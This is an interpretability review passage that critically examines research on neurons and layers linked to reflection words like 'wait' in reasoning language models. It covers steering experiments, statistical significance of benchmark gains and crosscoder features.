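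There is evidence from a related model that neuron scores grow with depth. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons of Qwen3-4B by how strongly and consistently each one contributes to its own layer's output. High scores became more common towards the end of the network on both mathematics and programming problems. A single ranking would have consisted mostly of late-layer neurons, so Wang and colleagues selected a fixed number from each layer. Their score does not compare two sets of texts, so it does not prove that the threshold misled Zhao and colleagues. But it produces a similar concentration in late layers without any contrast between long and short reasoning.

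Their score also accounts for variation between examples, which a plain average hides. For example, a neuron that differs by 80 in 10 of Zhao and colleagues' pairs and by 0 in the other 150 has an average difference of 5, so it passes the threshold.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) describes this bias towards certain layers in image-recognition networks, where raw activation scores favoured the middle layers and a gradient-based score favoured the first ones. Which layers are favoured therefore depends on the network and the score. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) addresses the same problem in gradient-based scores for a language model's weights by rescaling each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1.

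Some of these corrections would be unsuitable for locating the neurons. Taking a fixed number of neurons from each layer decides their distribution in advance. Rescaling each layer's scores from 0 to 1 gives the top neuron in every layer a score of 1, even in a layer where nothing responds to reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids both problems, since a layer with unusually many outliers will still stand out.

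Even a fair comparison of activations leaves out the length of each neuron's output vector. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) therefore multiplies each neuron's activation by that length. For example, a neuron with activation 5 and an output vector of length 0.2 adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, while a neuron with activation 1 and an output vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 2.

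It is also unclear which quantity Zhao and colleagues recorded. A neuron's activation in these models is the product of two terms, $\sigma(g_i \cdot x)$ and $k_i \cdot x$, but the paper's formula includes only the first. If they measured that term alone, a large difference would not show how much the neuron writes to the residual stream, or even whether it adds or subtracts its output vector.

Earlier layers can still carry relevant information, even though almost none of the selected neurons are before layer 18. In the same distilled model, Du and colleagues could distinguish prompts for detailed reasoning from prompts for concise reasoning starting at about layer 8.

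### The rise and decay after "wait"

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the neuron with the largest difference as the models answered a few MATH test questions. In the base and distilled models, its activation stayed near zero on most tokens and jumped at a few, mostly at the same positions in both models. The high values often came after "wait". When they aligned the activations around particular words, the curves for "the" and "1" were almost flat, while the curve for "wait" rose sharply and then fell.

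This pattern is hard to reconcile with the selection rule. A neuron that is active on one token in a hundred would need an average activation of 400 on those tokens to average 4 over all tokens. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they averaged over tokens, so the threshold may apply to some other summary, such as the values at selected positions.

"Wait" usually opens a sentence, whereas the comparison words "the" and "1" usually occur inside one, so Zhao and colleagues' neuron might simply respond to a new sentence or a change of direction. *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought* (2024) shows a similar pattern in one reasoning text, where neurons associated with logical connections became more active at the beginnings of sentences and neurons associated with arithmetic became more active inside equations. Other sentence openers, such as "So"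 and "Then", would have made a better comparison.

To describe the fall after "wait", Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to activations in the Qwen2.5-7B base model:

$$f(t) = a - b\log(t + c), \qquad a = 0.17,\quad b = 0.033,\quad c = -0.997$$

Here $t$ is the distance from "wait" in tokens. Zhao and colleagues fitted a logarithmic function, but they call the decay exponential in the preprint and in the abstract of the published version. On their conference poster, they call it only an "analytic decay". The table compares the fitted curve, assuming the logarithm is natural, with an exponential that has the same values at $t = 2$ and $t = 10$.

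| Tokens after "wait" | Fitted logarithmic curve | Exponential for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

An exponential loses the same fraction of its value with each token. The fitted curve loses more than half its value between the first token and the second, then flattens out. At 50 tokens, it is about seven times as high as the exponential. The high starting value comes almost entirely from $c$, which makes the logarithm's argument 0.003 at $t = 1$. Changing $c$ to −0.99 would lower the first value to 0.32 and leave the others almost unchanged. The formula also fails at long distances, because it becomes negative after about 173 tokens.

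These values are far below the selection threshold of 4, so they are probably not raw activations on the same scale. Zhao and colleagues multiply $f(t)$ by an adjustable factor to set how strongly they amplify the neurons at each token, so only its shape matters for this purpose.

An appendix to the preprint extends the result from one neuron to the average of the top 100. This average rises and falls around "wait" in the distilled model and in a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that the researchers had trained on 817 reasoning examples. A few neurons could move the average on their own, so the curves do not show that all 100 behave alike. The 32B model is also weak evidence of a natural pattern, because before training it the researchers had added a module to its last layer to amplify 100 selected neurons.

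### A response to reflection or a cause of it

A rise in activation that begins after "Wait" cannot have caused the model to choose that "Wait". In the pencil example, the model chooses "Wait" at the line break after "= 53." A neuron that contributes to that choice has to act at the line break or earlier. Activations at "Wait" and later tokens can affect only what follows, such as "let me check that". The fitted curve cannot show whether activation rose before the choice, because it has no value at "Wait" or at any token before it.

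The way Zhao and colleagues selected the neurons has the same limitation. The two base models processed responses that the distilled model had written, so they had not generated any of the "Wait"s themselves. A neuron could pass the threshold in those models simply by responding to reflective text.

The slow decay also suggests that other parts of the network are involved. A neuron's activation depends only on the current token's vector, so if it is still active 50 tokens after "Wait", either attention heads must have carried information forward from that word, or the current text must still be reflective in a way the neuron detects. The heads might, for example, give "Wait" a smaller share of their attention as more text accumulates, which would lower the neuron's activation without any change in the neuron itself.

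The neurons might still help a reflective passage continue, or make another "Wait" more likely later. Hu and colleagues distinguish features that promote words such as "Wait" from features that activate on particular reasoning words, and a single neuron could conceivably do both. A researcher could test this by comparing activations at line breaks before "Wait" with those at line breaks before "So".

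Neurons can also be chosen by their effect on a word instead of by their activation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT*, do this for the end-of-thinking token. They calculate how much its log probability increases when one neuron's output joins the residual stream:

$$I_i = \log p(w \mid r + m_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid r)$$

where $w$ is the token and $r$ is the residual stream just before the MLP layer adds its output. Applying the same score to "Wait" at the line break would find neurons that directly promote the word. It would miss neurons that act mainly through later layers, because it reads the token probabilities from the residual stream at the neuron's own layer.

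A more direct test would be to silence the neurons and, as a control, to silence random neurons from the same layers. Zhao and colleagues' preprint reports neither experiment. Dong and colleagues did compare their selected neurons with random ones. Steering the selected neurons raised accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 47.8 to 60.9 per cent, while steering random neurons lowered it to 34.8 per cent. But those percentages correspond to 11, 14 and 8 correct answers out of 23, and they measure accuracy rather than reflection. Zhao and colleagues' causal evidence comes from amplifying their neurons, and they had to insert "wait" into the text to make the model reflect reliably.

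## What happens when the late-layer neurons are amplified

Zhao and colleagues first multiplied the activations of their top 200 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B models by a constant factor of 1.2, 1.4 or 1.6 throughout the response. Larger factors made the text unstable. Amplification alone raised the reflection rate only slowly and didn't reliably improve accuracy. The results were much clearer when they also inserted "wait" after any sentence containing an equation, so that the model continued as if it had written the word. Their final method also inserts "wait" but concentrates the amplification just after it. The method requires no training, and they tested it on base models.

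### The method step by step

The method monitors the text as the model writes it:

1. When a sentence ends, count its digits. If there are five or more, insert "wait" at the start of the next sentence.
2. At each token after "wait", multiply the activations of 150 neurons, chosen for their higher average activation on long, reflective, correct responses.
3. Insert no further "wait" for the next four sentences.

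The multiplier comes from $f(t)$, the logarithmic curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted to the decay after "wait":

$$A' = A\,\big(1 + \alpha f(t)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the neuron's activation, $t$ is the distance from "wait" in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. With their setting of $\alpha = 4$ and a natural logarithm, the multipliers are:

| Tokens after "wait" | Multiplier |
|---|---|
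| 1 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 1.07 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

Over the first 50 tokens, the multiplier averages about 1.3, within the range of the constant factors in the earlier test. The main difference is that much of the extra strength falls on the first few tokens. Beyond about 173 tokens, the formula would weaken the neurons slightly, and Zhao and colleagues don't say after how many tokens the amplification stops.

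In the pencil example, "Five boxes of 12 make 60 pencils" has four digits, so the method would insert nothing. "She gives away 17, so 60 − 17 = 53" has eight, so the method would insert "wait" after it. It would do the same after "60 − 17 = 43", because the rule does not depend on whether the arithmetic is right. The sentences that follow also contain many digits, but the four-sentence pause lets the model finish its check uninterrupted.

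The amplification starts too late to affect the first token of the reflective passage, because the model predicts that token from its activations at "wait", where the curve is undefined.

Multiplying a neuron's activation also has little effect when the activation is close to zero. Zhao and colleagues' top neuron is near zero at most tokens in the base model and at almost all tokens in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, where they compare it to a dead neuron. Multiplication can therefore strengthen an existing activation but can hardly create one.

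### What each ingredient contributes

Zhao and colleagues also tested the ingredients separately. These are the results for the Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH-500:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Reflective responses (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.2 | 10.2 | 328 |
| Constant amplification | 69.2 | 11.4 | 329 |
| Inserted "wait" | 66.0 | 47.8 | 377 |
| Inserted "wait" and constant amplification | 66.4 | 45.4 | 385 |
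| Full method | 72.0 | 49.4 | 369 |

The inserted word accounts for nearly all of the increase in reflection. It added 188 reflective responses out of 500, while constant amplification added six. Some of the increase is automatic, because "wait" is on the list of phrases that Zhao and colleagues use to detect reflection. Unless they removed the insertions before counting, which they don't mention, every response with an inserted "wait" counted as reflective, whatever the model wrote next. The reflection rate would then mostly measure how many responses contained a sentence with five digits.

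They ran the same controls on Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The other benchmarks were AMC23, a set of 40 problems from American mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. They did not run Llama on AMC23. Across the 11 combinations of model and benchmark, inserting "wait" raised the reflection rate by 15 to 68 percentage points. Constant amplification alone changed it by −2 to +10 points, and the 10-point increase amounted to four responses out of 40. The reflection rate with the full method stayed within 7.5 points of the rate with insertion alone.

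Response length follows the same pattern. Inserting "wait" made the average response longer in all 11 cases. Constant amplification made it longer in six and shorter in five, about what chance would produce. Combining the inserted "wait" with timed amplification made responses shorter than inserting "wait" alone in eight of the 11. On AMC23, for example, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 436 words unmodified, 613 with the inserted "wait" and 444 with both.

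None of these conditions produced reasoning as long as a reasoning model's. The full method added only 41 words to Qwen2.5-7B's average response on MATH-500, whereas larger models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on long chains of thought averaged more than 3,600 tokens on the same problems.

Accuracy, however, fell in nine of the 11 cases when "wait" was inserted on its own, and in seven when constant amplification was used on its own. The full method raised accuracy in ten cases and left it unchanged in one. The accuracy gain is therefore associated with the timed amplification. Timing may not fully explain the gain, because Zhao and colleagues do not give the constant factor they used in these controls, so the constant amplification may also have been stronger or weaker overall.

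Their printed example suggests one way accuracy could rise without better checking. The question asks how many divisors 196 has. The unmodified response factorises 196 as 2² × 7², gives the formula for the number of divisors, and ends before applying it. With the full method, the model writes "Wait, I see the mistake here", repeats the same factorisation and completes the calculation to get 9. There was no mistake, and the benefit came from carrying on to an answer. (An earlier line in the same response, "196 ÷ 2 = 98", has six digits but no "wait" after it, so the actual rule must divide text into sentences in some way that the preprint leaves out.)

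### Which gains exceed sampling error

A benchmark score would come out somewhat differently on another set of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions, and of the difference between two scores:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

The standard error of unmodified Qwen2.5-7B's score is 2.1 points on MATH-500, 3.3 on GPQA and 7.9 on AMC23. A difference is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. The table gives accuracy before and after the full method for every base model Zhao and colleagues tested, with the standard error of the difference in brackets.

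| Base model | MATH-500 | AMC23 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 30.8 → 31.2 (2.9) | 12.5 → 20.0 (8.2) | 26.8 → 30.3 (4.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.6 → 18.6 (2.4) | – | 22.7 → 28.8 (4.4) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.8 → 31.2 (2.9) | – | 27.3 → 28.3 (4.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 → 72.0 (2.9) | 45.0 → 57.5 (11.1) | 30.3 → 35.9 (4.7) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.0 → 76.0 (2.8) | 65.0 → 65.0 (10.7) | 33.8 → 37.9 (4.8) |
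| Qwen2.5-32B | – | 45.0 → 62.5 (11.0) | 38.4 → 40.4 (4.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 → 11.8 (2.0) | – | 29.3 → 30.8 (4.6) |

Only the 8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 passes. On GPQA, several of the models score close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, both before and after amplification.

This test is conservative because both runs answer the same questions. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error, but Zhao and colleagues don't publish the figures needed for this. Qwen2.5-7B's gain on MATH-500 is a net 14 questions, which would be just significant if the method corrected 32 answers and spoiled 18, but only 1.4 standard errors if it corrected 57 and spoiled 43. On AMC23, the same model's gain of 12.5 points is five questions. Even in the best case, where the method corrected five answers and spoiled none, chance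 alone would produce a result this one-sided one time in 16, so the gain can't meet the usual threshold of one in 20.

Scores also vary between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B base model on AMC23 ten times. Its average score was 30.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points between runs. Zhao and colleagues report 45.0 per cent for the same model, and this 15-point difference is larger than the method's reported gain. Their AMC23 scores for the training-free method are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a single response to each of 40 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on a benchmark this small.

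The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is large by comparison. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, three reinforcement-learning methods raised the same base model's score from 64.3 per cent to between 76.5 and 79.4. The results for this model are also the clearest evidence that the timed amplification adds something to the inserted word. Inserting "wait" alone lowered the model's score to 64.0 per cent, while the full method reached 76.0, a difference of 12 points and more than four standard errors. The same difference is 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, each a little over two standard errors.

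The scores rise in 16 of 17 cases and never fall. This would be very unlikely if the method had no effect and the cases were independent, but they aren't independent, because the models answer the same questions. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they chose five digits, four sentences, 150 neurons and $\alpha = 4$. If they chose these settings by trying several on the same benchmarks, some of the consistency would come from that choice.

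### Whether the neurons govern length and reflection

In Zhao and colleagues' controls, strengthening the neurons without inserting "wait" barely changed output length or self-reflection. Once "wait" was in the text, strengthening them mostly affected accuracy. A digit counter outside the model determined when it would reflect. These results are evidence against the claim in the paper's abstract that the activations "greatly govern" output length and self-reflection. They fit a smaller role, in which the neurons influence how a reflective passage continues rather than whether one begins.

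Multiplying activations by a constant is a weak test of neurons that are usually near zero, so it could miss a real ability to start reflection. On MATH-500, it still cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 9.8 to 5.0 per cent and lengthened its responses by more than a third, while the reflection rate rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

A fairer test would set the neurons' activations to specific values instead of multiplying them. A researcher could record the activations before and after a "wait" that a reasoning model writes unprompted, then set the same neurons in a base model to those values at a line break where it would normally continue with "So". If the base model then wrote "wait", the neurons would be sufficient to start reflection in that setting.

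The accuracy gain does not show that these particular neurons matter, because Zhao and colleagues did not amplify random neurons from the same layers on the same schedule. Perhaps any moderate disturbance after "wait" would help a base model move on to an answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) shows why such a control is necessary. The study edited selected units to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly, and compared each edit with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. In a model labelled E2B, with its thinking mode on, the selected edit left one loop in 48 responses, and four of the five random edits did at least as well.

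Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, did run random controls in a similar experiment. They collected good and bad reasoning chains for MATH problems and selected neurons by the ratio of their average activations on the two, which avoids favouring layers with large activations. Most of the selected neurons were still in the middle and later layers, and the last layer had the most. Multiplying their activations by 1.1 raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 2.5 points in five instruction-tuned models, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons changed it by −0.8 to 0.0 points. Setting the selected neurons to zero in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model left it almost unable to solve the problems, while zeroing random neurons did little harm.

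Late-layer neurons can therefore have a specific effect on mathematical accuracy. However, Tang and colleagues did not measure reflection or length, and a model that fails every problem may have lost the ability to write coherent text. They succeeded with a factor of only 1.1, which suggests that strong amplification is unnecessary. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when they steered about 50 neurons at moderate strength. On the 2024 AIME, it was about 6 points lower when they steered 2,000.

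### A trained gate in the last layer

Zhao and colleagues also built a version in which training sets the amplification. They added a gate to 100 selected neurons in the last layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each neuron $i$, the gate multiplies the activation by a number that depends on the current token's vector $x$:

$$A_i' = A_i \cdot \beta\, S(w_i \cdot x)$$

$S$ is the sigmoid, and training sets the vector $w_i$ and the shared scale $\beta$. The multiplier lies between 0 and $\beta$, so the gate can weaken a neuron as well as strengthen it. Training on examples can determine when the gate does either, so the model no longer needs an inserted "wait" or a fitted curve.

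The gate was only part of what they trained. In the other 63 layers they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a compact addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank, so the two together contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Zhao and colleagues used rank 64 alongside the gate. They compared the result with LoRA at rank 256 in every layer and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. They trained all three versions on the 817 worked solutions of *LIMO* (2025), a small, carefully selected training set. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then average response length in tokens.

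| Training method | Parameters trained | MATH-500 | AMC23 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 91.6%; 3,643 | 92.5%; 14,171 | 69.2%; 7,770 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 6.15% | 91.6%; 3,953 | 85.0%; 14,828 | 66.2%; 8,508 |
| Gate and LoRA, rank 64 | 1.51% | 90.2%; 3,754 | 88.8%; 7,077 | 70.0%; 8,593 |

The three models are close in accuracy. On GPQA, the gated model leads full fine-tuning by about two questions and LoRA by about eight. The preprint's figure of 70.02 per cent is impossible with one response to each of 198 questions, and may be a slip for 70.20, or 139 correct. For AMC23, Zhao and colleagues averaged 16 responses per question, which reduces random variation between runs, but the test has only 40 questions. The original *LIMO* model, also fully fine-tuned, scored 94.8 per cent on MATH-500. That is 3.2 points above Zhao and colleagues' own fully fine-tuned model,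 a larger gap than any on MATH-500 in their comparison.

The response lengths are weak evidence that the gate switches on long reasoning. On AMC23, the gated model's responses were half as long as those of the other two models, while on MATH-500 and GPQA the lengths were similar. Zhao and colleagues present the shorter responses as an efficiency gain. If the gate caused the difference, it shortened the reasoning even though it was designed to amplify long-reasoning neurons.

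But compared with the LoRA baseline, the gated model has a gate, a quarter of the rank and no low-rank update in the last layer, and any of these could explain a difference in score. The gate is also only about 0.1 per cent of what Zhao and colleagues trained. The model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so 100 gate vectors and one scale come to 512,001 parameters, out of roughly 500 million. The rest are in the low-rank updates, spread over the first 63 layers. They nonetheless conclude that a small, identifiable set of parameters can elicit long reasoning.

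The low-rank updates could plausibly have produced these scores without the gate. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on DeepSeek-R1's responses using LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible, in all layers. This recovered 73 to 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement on three reasoning benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues used rank-64 updates alongside their gate, which have far more capacity than rank-1 updates.

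The poster by Zhao and colleagues adds that the same tuning recipe works on Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The preprint covers that range only with the training-free method and uses the gate in just one model. Measuring the gate's contribution would require training that model again with the same rank-64 updates and no gate, and once more with the gate on 100 random last-layer neurons.

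## From the middle layers to the word "wait"

If the late-layer neurons mainly influence how a reflective passage continues, some other part of the network has to start it. Du and colleagues studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, layer by layer at the positions just before "Wait", such as the line break after "= 53." in the pencil example. In their account, early-to-middle layers represent how much to think, later layers make "but" or "so" more likely, and "Wait" becomes likely only in the last few layers. They also argue that each stage causes the next.

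### Three ranges of layers

Du and colleagues used their paired prompts for detailed and concise reasoning to locate the setting. The activations from the two kinds of prompt are clearly separate from about layer 8 in the distilled model and layer 11 in Qwen3. Under the logit lens, the difference between them favoured words such as "detailed" and "extensive", and reversing its sign favoured "concise" and "shorter". The favoured words also included synonyms and related Chinese words, which suggests that the difference represents the meaning of the instruction and not just the word "detailed" in the prompt.

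To study the later stages, Du and colleagues had the models solve the same 200 GSM8K problems under an ordinary prompt, always taking the most likely token. They collected every position where the next token was "Wait", which gave 535 positions in the distilled model and 1,553 in Qwen3, or about three and eight per problem. They then decoded the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities and averaged these over all the positions. In the distilled model, words such as "but", "however", "so" and "therefore" ranked high around layer 18, while "Wait" entered the top 20 only at layer 21 and then kept rising. In Qwen3, the corresponding layers were 23 and 26.

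The table gives the ranges they settled on. They count layers from 0, so the last layers are 27 and 35.

| Du and colleagues' name | Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B | Words the logit lens favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-control layers | 8–15 | 11–22 | "detailed" or "concise" |
| Semantic-pivot layers | 16–21 | 23–27 | "but" or "so" |
| Behaviour-overt layers | 22–27 | 28–35 | "Wait" |

The last range also contains most of the neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected. In a smaller distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues found that the average outputs of the final layer's attention heads had the largest projections onto the reflection direction. They suggest that this layer directly controls words such as "wait".

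### What the logit lens readings leave open

Du and colleagues kept only the positions where the model's next token was "Wait". Because the models always took the most likely token, "Wait" necessarily ranked first in the last layer at these positions. The informative results are how late in the layers "Wait" rises and which words rank high before it does.

However, the researchers did not decode the positions where the model went on to write "So" instead. "But" and "so" both often begin sentences, so both might rank highly in the pivot layers at any line break. Comparing the two sets of positions would show whether the balance between "but" and "so" at layer 18 predicts which word the model goes on to write.

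The word groups also overlap. Du and colleagues formed a turning-point group and a summarising group by matching the top 50 tokens at one pivot layer against published lists of English and Chinese connectives. They took the reflection group from the top ten tokens at the last layer. "Wait", "But" and "Let" are in both the turning-point group and the reflection group. They track the shared words separately and find that these words account for much of the turning-point group's high probability in the last layers. Their group of non-reflective tokens includes "Alternatively", which Yan and colleagues count as a reflection marker.

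The pivot stage could be an early, less specific form of the last one. A vector turning towards "Wait" may also favour other words that models use in similar places. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into chains of thought and collected the cases in which the model still gave the right final answer. They subtracted the model's activations during ordinary answers from those during the recovered ones. In a 32-billion-parameter distilled model, the resulting direction's logit-lens scores were 2.68 for "Wait", 2.65 for a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually", 2.60 for "however" and 2.58 for "but". One direction can therefore favour all these words almost equally.

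A model's training data partly determines which of these words it writes. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one model trained on reasoning traces that opens sentences with "but" 98 times per 1,000 tokens and uses "wait" only 0.2 times. For that model, "but" would itself be the reflection marker, so the pivot words and the final marker would no longer be separate.

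Averaging over every "Wait" may also combine different processes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a chain of thought and finds that many "wait"s occur near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, the model tends to use "wait" to extend or reconsider its reasoning, and after the jump, to introduce a check or restatement. Du and colleagues probably averaged over both kinds, and the readings in the middle layers could differ between them.

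### Changing the setting for how much to think

Du and colleagues tested their causal claim by adding "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt, or by steering the latent-control layers along the direction from concise to detailed. They then measured what changed at the positions before "Wait".

As expected, "Be detailed" raised the projection onto that direction throughout the latent-control layers and "Be concise" lowered it. Neither prompt changed it consistently in earlier layers. The researchers had computed the direction at the end of the prompt, so this shows that well into the chain of thought, either the setting is still present or the model reads it again from the prompt.

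For the pivot layers, they used the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities at layer $\ell$:

$$D_\ell = \frac{\bar{p}_\ell(\text{turning-point words})}{\bar{p}_\ell(\text{summarising words})}$$

The ratio of turning-point words to summarising words rose with the instruction "Be detailed" and fell with "Be concise". Steering also shifted the ratio in both directions, and stronger steering shifted it further. Du and colleagues interpret this as competition between the two groups, but the ratio can change when only one group does. If turning-point words stay at 20 per cent while summarising words fall from 10 to 5 per cent, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4.

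In the last layers, encouraging more thinking made the reflection words more likely and the other leading candidates less likely, and discouraging it did the reverse. The researchers repeated the steering experiment on the distilled model at 371 positions before "Hmm", and at 731 positions before "Wait" in its answers to medical exam questions. Both showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to one word or to arithmetic.

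Steering the latent-control layers also changed the length of the whole response more reliably than steering similar groups of layers elsewhere. Extending the steering to neighbouring layers made the text more likely to break down. The exact boundaries of this eight-layer range are uncertain, though. In *S3-CoT*, a companion paper on shortening chains of thought, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered 15 consecutive layers of the same distilled model at moderate strength and still got stable text.

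The companion paper also found such a direction in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, two models without this kind of reasoning training, and used it to shorten their answers. The direction is therefore not specific to reflection and looks more like a general control for how long or detailed an answer is, which a reasoning model carries out partly by writing "Wait".

### What blocking the middle stage would add

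These experiments show that the latent-control layers can influence both the pivot words and "Wait", but not that the influence on "Wait" passes through the pivot words. Whatever steering adds at layer 8 stays in the residual stream, so the last layers could use it directly.

A simple linear model makes the difference clear. Let $c$ be the position along the direction from concise to detailed, $q$ the balance between "but" and "so" in the pivot layers, and $r$ the final score of "Wait" minus that of "So":

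$$q = k\,c, \qquad r = a\,c + b\,q = (a + bk)\,c$$

The term $bk$ is the part of the effect that passes through the pivot words, and $a$ is the part that bypasses them. Suppose $k = 1$. The table gives the effect of raising $c$ by 1 in two invented networks:

| | Chain ($a = 0$, $b = 2$) | By-product ($a = 2$, $b = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in pivot balance | +1 | +1 |
| Change in "Wait" score | +2 | +2 |
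| Change in "Wait" score with the pivot balance held fixed | 0 | +2 |

In the by-product network, the pivot words have no effect on "Wait". Steering still gives the same results in both networks, and Du and colleagues report results of this kind. Only the last row distinguishes the two networks, and it requires an experiment they did not run: steering the latent-control layers while preventing the pivot layers from responding. Another test would be to change only the pivot balance, which would raise "Wait" by 2 in the chain network and have no effect on it in the by-product network.

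The intervention would have to be narrow. Restoring the whole residual stream at layer 21 to its unsteered value would remove most of the effect on "Wait" whatever the mechanism, because it would undo everything that steering had changed at that position. A better test would restore only the component that separates "but" from "so", and separately restore a random component of equal size as a control. Even then, a negative result would be inconclusive if the pivot layers also represent the turn in a form that the logit lens does not translate into words.

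*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) tests connections of this kind in a circuit that keeps track of objects that swap places. It uses causal mediation analysis to find evidence for a mechanism at particular tokens, then applies path patching, which changes what one attention head passes to another without changing its effect on the rest of the network. One group of heads was active in some models' circuits, but none of them remained in Gemma-9B's circuit after the researchers pruned it. A stage that seems essential in one model may therefore be unnecessary in another.

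### Signals that arrive before the line break

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give better evidence for an early, wordless stage. They studied backtracking, in which a model switches to a different approach, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They derived a steering direction from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Steering with this direction at layer 10 of 32 made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and it worked better than a direction taken at the moment of backtracking.

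The logit lens did not map this direction to "wait" or "but", at least when the direction was computed from the base model's activations. Directions from later layers did map to such words but were less effective for steering. This supports Du and colleagues' view that the cause of a reflection marker appears in the network before the marker can be read there, but it doesn't show that the signal goes through a stage of "but" and "so".

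The timing also shows that an analysis of the line break alone is incomplete. Information from the previous sentence can reach the line break only through attention heads, so the sequence of layers there may be only the last part of a longer route. In the pencil example, the signal might first appear while the model is writing "She gives away 17", before it reaches the wrong answer.

Ward and colleagues' direction can't fully explain when a model backtracks, because it is present in much of the text where no backtracking follows and sometimes absent where backtracking does follow. They suggest that several signals work together. They also found that adding random noise to the activations slightly increased the use of "wait" while the text remained coherent, though much less than their direction did. Du and colleagues report no comparable test with random directions, so some of their increase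 in reflection words could come simply from disturbing the activations.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Ward, Lin and colleagues investigated whether it represents uncertainty, but they write in an Alignment Forum post that the results are so far inconclusive. Yan and colleagues have indirect evidence that uncertainty matters. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, in 50,456 pairs of consecutive reasoning steps. Entropy averaged 0.73 in steps just before reflection and 0.60 in steps before ordinary reasoning. The difference is only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the model still reflects after many confident steps and continues with ordinary reasoning after many uncertain ones.

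### Crosscoder features that promote or suppress "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues worked backwards from the word "wait" to find what affects its probability. They used the same distilled Llama model as Ward and colleagues. Individual neurons often mix several functions, so the researchers divided the residual stream into learned features instead.

An autoencoder is a network that converts a vector into a code and then reconstructs the vector from it. In a sparse autoencoder, the code has many entries, called features, but only a few are active at a time, which makes it more likely that each one has a recognisable meaning. A crosscoder extends this to more than one set of activations. Troitskii and colleagues trained theirs jointly on the reasoning model and its base model, reading the same text. It computes one list of feature activations $f$ from both residual streams and reconstructs both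 streams from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E_B x_B + E_R x_R + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}_B = V_B f + b_B, \qquad \hat{x}_R = V_R f + b_R$$

The subscripts $B$ and $R$ stand for the base and reasoning models, $E$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column $k$ of $V_R$ is the vector $v_k$ that feature $k$ contributes to the reasoning model's residual stream. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on each active feature, weighted by the lengths of its vectors in the two models.

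According to the published version, Troitskii and colleagues trained crosscoders at layers 7, 15 and 23. They ran their steering experiments at layer 15, about halfway through the network. Each crosscoder has 32,768 features, eight for every dimension of the residual stream.

To rank the features, the researchers cut off chains of thought just before "wait" and applied activation times gradient:

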